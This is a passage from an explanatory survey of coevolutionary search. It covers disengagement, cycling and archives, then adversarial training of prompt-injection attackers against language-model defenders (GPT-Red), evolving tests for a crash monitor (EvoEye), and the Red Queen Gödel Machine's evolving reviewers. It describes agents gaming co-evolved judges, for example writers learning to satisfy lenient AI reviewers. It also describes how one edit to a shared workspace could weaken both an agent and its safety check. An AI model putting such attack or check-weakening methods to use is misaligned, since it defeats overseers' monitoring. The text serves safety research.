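Coevolution can stall if one population gets too far ahead, a failure called disengagement. Suppose brake controllers evolve against driving tests, and the tests evolve to speeds of 100 m/s on ice. Every controller then fails every test, so selection cannot favor one controller over another.

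Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, use a simple game to show how selection can fail when one population always beats the other. Each player is a string of 100 bits, and the player with more ones wins. Two populations start with all zeros and compete against each other. When mutation was equally likely to write a one or a zero, competition drove both populations to 100 ones. In another run, mutation wrote a one 75% of the time in one population and 25% of the time in the other. Both reached about 50 ones by generation 150, but then every member of the favored population began to beat every member of the other. Because all members of a population now had the same score, selection had no effect. The favored population drifted up to about 75 ones, and the other fell back to about 25.

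Cycling can occur when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a pattern that Watson and Pollack (2001) describe in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. If a population consists of A, C can take over because it beats A. B then replaces C, and A replaces B. Each newcomer beats its predecessor, so the population appears from its scores to improve steadily, but after three replacements it consists of A again.

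*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) defines forgetting as the loss of an ability to beat an earlier opponent. Suppose the brake controllers learn to stop on ice, and the tests then shift to fog. The tests no longer select for braking on ice, so mutations can destroy that ability without lowering the controllers' scores on the current tests.

### Archives and limits on difficulty

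An archive of past opponents helps prevent forgetting. The Hall of Fame, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997, stores the best member of each generation and tests new candidates against stored opponents as well as current ones. Testing takes more computation as the archive grows, so later methods keep only some of the members.

One way to make that selection is to treat the result against each opponent as a separate objective and keep only the undominated members. In the cycle of A, B and C, each wins once and loses once, so none dominates another and the archive keeps all three. A newcomer that beats all three dominates them. This method therefore separates a real advance from another step around the cycle, at least against the opponents in the archive.

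To prevent disengagement, a search can reward tests for being moderately hard. Cartlidge and Bullock proposed this in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), where results on sorting networks suggested that it can help with practical problems. If a test defeats a share x of its opponents, its fitness is

2x/v − x²/v²,

where v is between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, the hardest tests still score highest. At v = 0.5, a test that defeats half its opponents scores 1, and a test that defeats all of them scores 0. A good value of v is hard to choose in advance, so a later method adjusts it during the search. According to Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, this method produced good sorting networks and maze-solving agents with much less computation than a Pareto archive needed.

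Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared the adjustable formula with their own remedy for disengagement. When the gap between the populations widens, their method replaces some of the leading population's best members with its worst, and some of the trailing population's worst members with its best. In the bit game, it prevented disengagement in all 50 runs at 38 settings of the mutation bias, compared with 12 for the adjustable formula. But each method reached 100 ones in every run at only 18 settings, so keeping the populations engaged does not ensure that they find the best solution.

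A minimal criterion is a simpler limit that keeps any test neither too easy nor too hard for the current systems. POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, applied this rule to obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It pairs each course with a walker, mutates the courses and keeps new ones that meet the criterion. It also tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better. POET's walkers solved some courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch, so intermediate courses can help training. But a walker that masters its own course may still fail on others. Q-DEG, the robot-arm method described earlier, applies a similar limit by giving a score of zero to scenes in which the robot always fails.

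### Attackers and defenders of language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 trained attackers and defenders of language models together, using reinforcement learning instead of evolution. The two approaches have similar problems because each side's score depends on its current opponents.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) argues for joint training because defenses built on fixed sets of attacks are brittle. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a 17.33% improvement in safety from training against an attacker that also learns, compared with training against a static one.

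OpenAI used this approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write prompt injections, which are instructions placed in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can change only one designated part of that material, but it can test drafts on the defender. It earns a reward if its final attack is valid and succeeds. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it cannot do well by refusing to do anything.

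In a controlled comparison, defenders became more robust when their attacker was also learning than when it was frozen. But with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, it found attacks specific to each, many of which did not work on the others. Varied opponents therefore serve much the same purpose as diversity in an evolving population.

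Wallace and colleagues also checked for forgetting by running saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had kept its earlier skills. A developer concerned with safety also needs to check whether the latest defender still resists old attacks.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise outside the training scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. GPT-5.6 did less well on several held-out sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar scenarios, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so, as with Rainbow Teaming, an attack developed against GPT-5.6 itself might succeed more often.

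### A collision monitor that learns from its mistakes

A developer can also evolve tests for the monitor that watches a system. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor to predict, from a driving system's internal signals, whether the car would crash within three seconds. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find simulated scenarios that the monitor misjudged.

A scenario's fitness is the average gap between the monitor's risk score and the correct answer, which is 1 if a crash follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.1 just before a crash is an error of 0.9, and so is a score of 0.9 when no crash is coming. The search makes small changes to a scenario if the monitor does poorly in similar ones and few of them have been simulated. Otherwise, it is more likely to try a random scenario. After every ten simulations, it retrains the monitor and recalculates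 all the errors, since scenarios that were once difficult may now be easy.

The table gives F1-scores, which account for both missed crashes and false alarms, with the alarm threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The hard cases are crashes in the test set that the initial monitor missed.

| Monitor | Highway, all | Highway, hard | Intersection, all | Intersection, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 28.4% | 36.5% | 64.8% | 49.9% |
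| Retrained on random scenarios | 31.3% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 55.6% |
| Retrained on crashes found by a genetic algorithm | 28.6% | 42.4% | 64.6% | 59.0% |
| EvoEye | 32.7% | 52.1% | 64.9% | 62.0% |

Any retraining should improve results on the hard cases somewhat, because these were defined by the initial monitor's failures. The fairer comparison is with the other retrained monitors, which EvoEye outperforms by 3 to 11 percentage points. Searching for the monitor's errors was more useful than searching for crashes, some of which the monitor could already predict.

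On the full test sets, EvoEye's lead over random scenarios was only about one point. The initial monitor's highway score had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across three training runs, so this lead could be due to chance. The driving system did not change in these experiments, and the simulator's collision record determined the correct answers. If the driving system had also been learning, the monitor would have needed new tests after each update.

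### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) builds on the successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine and also lets the judge evolve. Each entry in its archive is a workspace that contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge the results and an agent that can edit all of them. For example, a paper writer shares a workspace with a paper reviewer.

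If the reviewer changed constantly, a higher score could mean that the papers had improved or that the reviewer had become more lenient. The system therefore divides the search into epochs:

1. Freeze one evaluator and use it for the whole epoch.
2. Meanwhile, test possible replacements on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with answers from people or software tests.
3. At the end of the epoch, install the evaluator with the best anchor score. In a tie, keep the current one.
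4. If the evaluator has changed, delete every score that depended on the old one. Rescore old versions when the search returns to them.

The anchor consists of acceptance decisions for human-written papers, human grades for Olympiad proofs, or code changes with known outcomes. The system compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers. An evaluator with 80 right answers out of 100 scores about 0.73, while one with 9 out of 10 scores only about 0.64 because there is less evidence for its accuracy.

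Step 4 follows the same principle as rechecking old versions under new tests. When Iacob and colleagues turned off the deletion of old scores, outdated evidence accumulated and the system eventually stopped replacing its reviewer. When they kept the reviewer fixed from the start, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer guide the search.

The main coding experiment used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The benchmark's tests scored the coding agent throughout, and an evolving code reviewer provided a second score. The baseline was a similar self-improving system with fixed evaluation. The Red Queen system solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the baseline solved 21 (75.0%). With so few tasks and only one search per system, this difference could easily be due to chance.

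The reviewer's contribution is also doubtful. The system had replaced the reviewer only three times before producing the winning coder, and every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their decisions gave the search almost no information about which patches were good. If the system has a real advantage, it may come from other changes, such as improvements to code that the coder and reviewer share. Of the accepted code edits, 83% changed this shared code.

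Another experiment changed the tests on a fixed schedule instead of evolving them. Agents wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot to walk, while the system gradually added larger obstacles. The agents then wrote rewards for jumping. All five searches with the obstacle schedule produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it. The sample is small, but the result suggests that changing tests can be useful without coevolution.

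### Reviewers that prefer AI-written papers

For scientific papers, the only available scores came from AI reviewers. Each writer produced 100 papers, and the table shows how many each of the four reviewers accepted. The last row comes from a search that used about five times as many tokens.

| Writer | Sakana's reviewer | Hyperagents' reviewer | Baseline's reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Average |
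|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8% |
| Red Queen, similar search cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8% |
| Red Queen, longer search | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5% |

The Red Queen writers' acceptance rates were 1.78 and 1.86 times the baseline's. One of the four AI reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, but without it the ratios are still about 1.64 and 1.70. No human experts read the papers, so the result shows only that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers. The reviewers also disagreed widely, accepting between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers.

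The baseline's reviewer accepted between 1.42 and 1.91 times as many AI-written papers as human-written ones. To reduce this preference, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. With this adversarial objective, a reviewer's score was

½ × accuracy on good human papers + ¼ × accuracy on weak human papers + ¼ × share of collected AI papers rejected.

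A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores only ½. The selected reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers. It was 80% accurate on human-written papers, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer. Half of the human-written papers deserved acceptance according to the anchor, so these figures imply that the selected reviewer accepted about 31 of the 50 good papers and only one of the 50 weak ones.

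Similar acceptance rates do not prove that the reviewer is fair, because a fair reviewer would accept fewer of the AI-written papers if they were worse than the human-written ones. The adversarial objective also rewards rejecting every collected paper, whatever its quality, so a reviewer could score well by recognizing the style of AI writing.

The risk of using judges that evolve with the agents they score is clearer in the proof-writing experiment. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. But one of the three graders had evolved with the Red Queen prover. Without that grader, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The Red Queen prover still beat the self-improving baseline, which averaged 3.60.

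The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes the work as preliminary and calls for longer searches to find out how far the method can scale.

### Coevolved evaluators as safety checks

A coevolved evaluator can help find faults, but these experiments do not support using one as the only safety check. The last DeepSWE reviewer, the best in its lineage, still accepted 20.8% of failing patches and rejected 65% of passing ones. If it accepted unsafe patches at the same 20.8% rate and its errors were independent, at least one of ten unsafe patches would get through about 90% of the time.

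A better anchor score does not guarantee better judgment during the search. The first three replacements raised the DeepSWE reviewer's anchor score from 0.03 to 0.22, but the reviewers still accepted most failing patches. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor limits what evaluators can learn. For instance, if an anchor contains no program that keeps using a withdrawn permission, an evaluator that misses this fault can score as well as one that catches it.

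The tests can change freely if something outside the search determines whether a failure is real. Sorting networks were checked by whether the list came out in order, and EvoEye by the simulator's collision record. When the evaluator evolves too, the agents must not be able to change the anchor, the rule for replacing evaluators or the record of what each version did. The Red Queen system keeps its scoring code fixed and hides validation results from the agent that makes the edits. A safety check should also run outside the workspace that the agent and evaluator share, because one edit to that workspace could weaken both.

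People still need to update the anchor when they discover a new kind of failure or change the rules, and then retest the current evaluator. They also need to label some of the system's recent outputs, because an anchor of human-written papers does not measure how well a reviewer judges AI-written ones.
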